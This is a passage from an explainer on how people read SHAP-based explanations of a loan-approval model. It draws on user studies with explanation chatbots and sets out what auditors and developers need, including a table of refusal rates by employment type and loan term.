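People expect a test question to have an answer, which may have discouraged them from choosing "cannot tell". The chatbots could also have taught people to choose it more often, whatever the question. But accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions also rose, so many participants must have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. Even with the better chatbot, participants got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

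In an exploratory analysis of the chats, 77.5% of the questions people asked went beyond what their display could show. Among people shown SHAP values, the most common of these questions was what to change.

Making the display clearer may not help. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of explanation in an experiment with 200 people. Feature importance was one of the two that people understood best, and also one of the two from which they most often drew unsupported conclusions. People who drew such conclusions tended to be more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

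A local attribution can still help someone challenge a decision. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, found SHAP plots confusing and only partly suitable for this purpose, but one thought they would show customers where to ask further questions. Together with the chatbot results, this suggests that a letter should give the reason and explain what it means in practice. Q's letter could say that high debt was the main reason, that the bank would have approved a short loan, and that reducing debt to the middle level would not have been enough.

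### What an auditor needs

An auditor who saw only Q's attributions would learn that a long loan counted toward refusal, and one who saw only P's would learn the opposite. Neither could tell that the effect depends on employment type. People easily overlook this limit. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people, and all of them assumed that the trends in one person's ICE curves would hold for other applicants.

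Averaging the attributions over a group isn't enough either. Among self-employed applicants, employment type has a SHAP value of +0.5 with a long loan and −0.5 with a short one, so the average is zero. The overall refusal rate is also the same for self-employed and salaried applicants. The pattern appears only when the auditor divides the applicants by both features:

| Employment type | Refusal rate, short loan | Refusal rate, long loan | All loans |
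|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 67.3% | 2% | 34.7% |
| Self-employed | 2% | 67.3% | 34.7% |

The permutation ranking puts loan term and employment type first, which could have led the auditor to this table, but it doesn't show who benefits. To judge whether the difference in the table is justified, the auditor also needs to know how often each group repays its loans.

Refusal rates are also harder to manipulate than explanations because they come from decisions about real applicants, not from artificial cases like those used in the attack Mase and colleagues describe.

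### What a developer needs

A developer who wants a simpler model may start by dropping the feature with the lowest global score, which here is bankruptcy. The loss of accuracy is small, but it occurs entirely among applicants with a bankruptcy. The retrained model approves two thirds of them, including P. By the original model's estimate, these newly approved applicants have a 92% chance of default on average.

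The developer can find this out by running both models on the same applicants and checking what those whose decisions changed have in common. Ranking features by their largest single SHAP value, which puts bankruptcy first, would also give a warning. If the developer wants to find faults rather than remove features, a curve is more useful than either ranking, as the asthma curve was in the pneumonia model.

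Technical training doesn't guarantee that developers will read these displays correctly. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and an additive model to look for common problems in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Most participants in Xuan and colleagues' chatbot study had little technical knowledge, so it is unclear whether the chatbot would also help developers.
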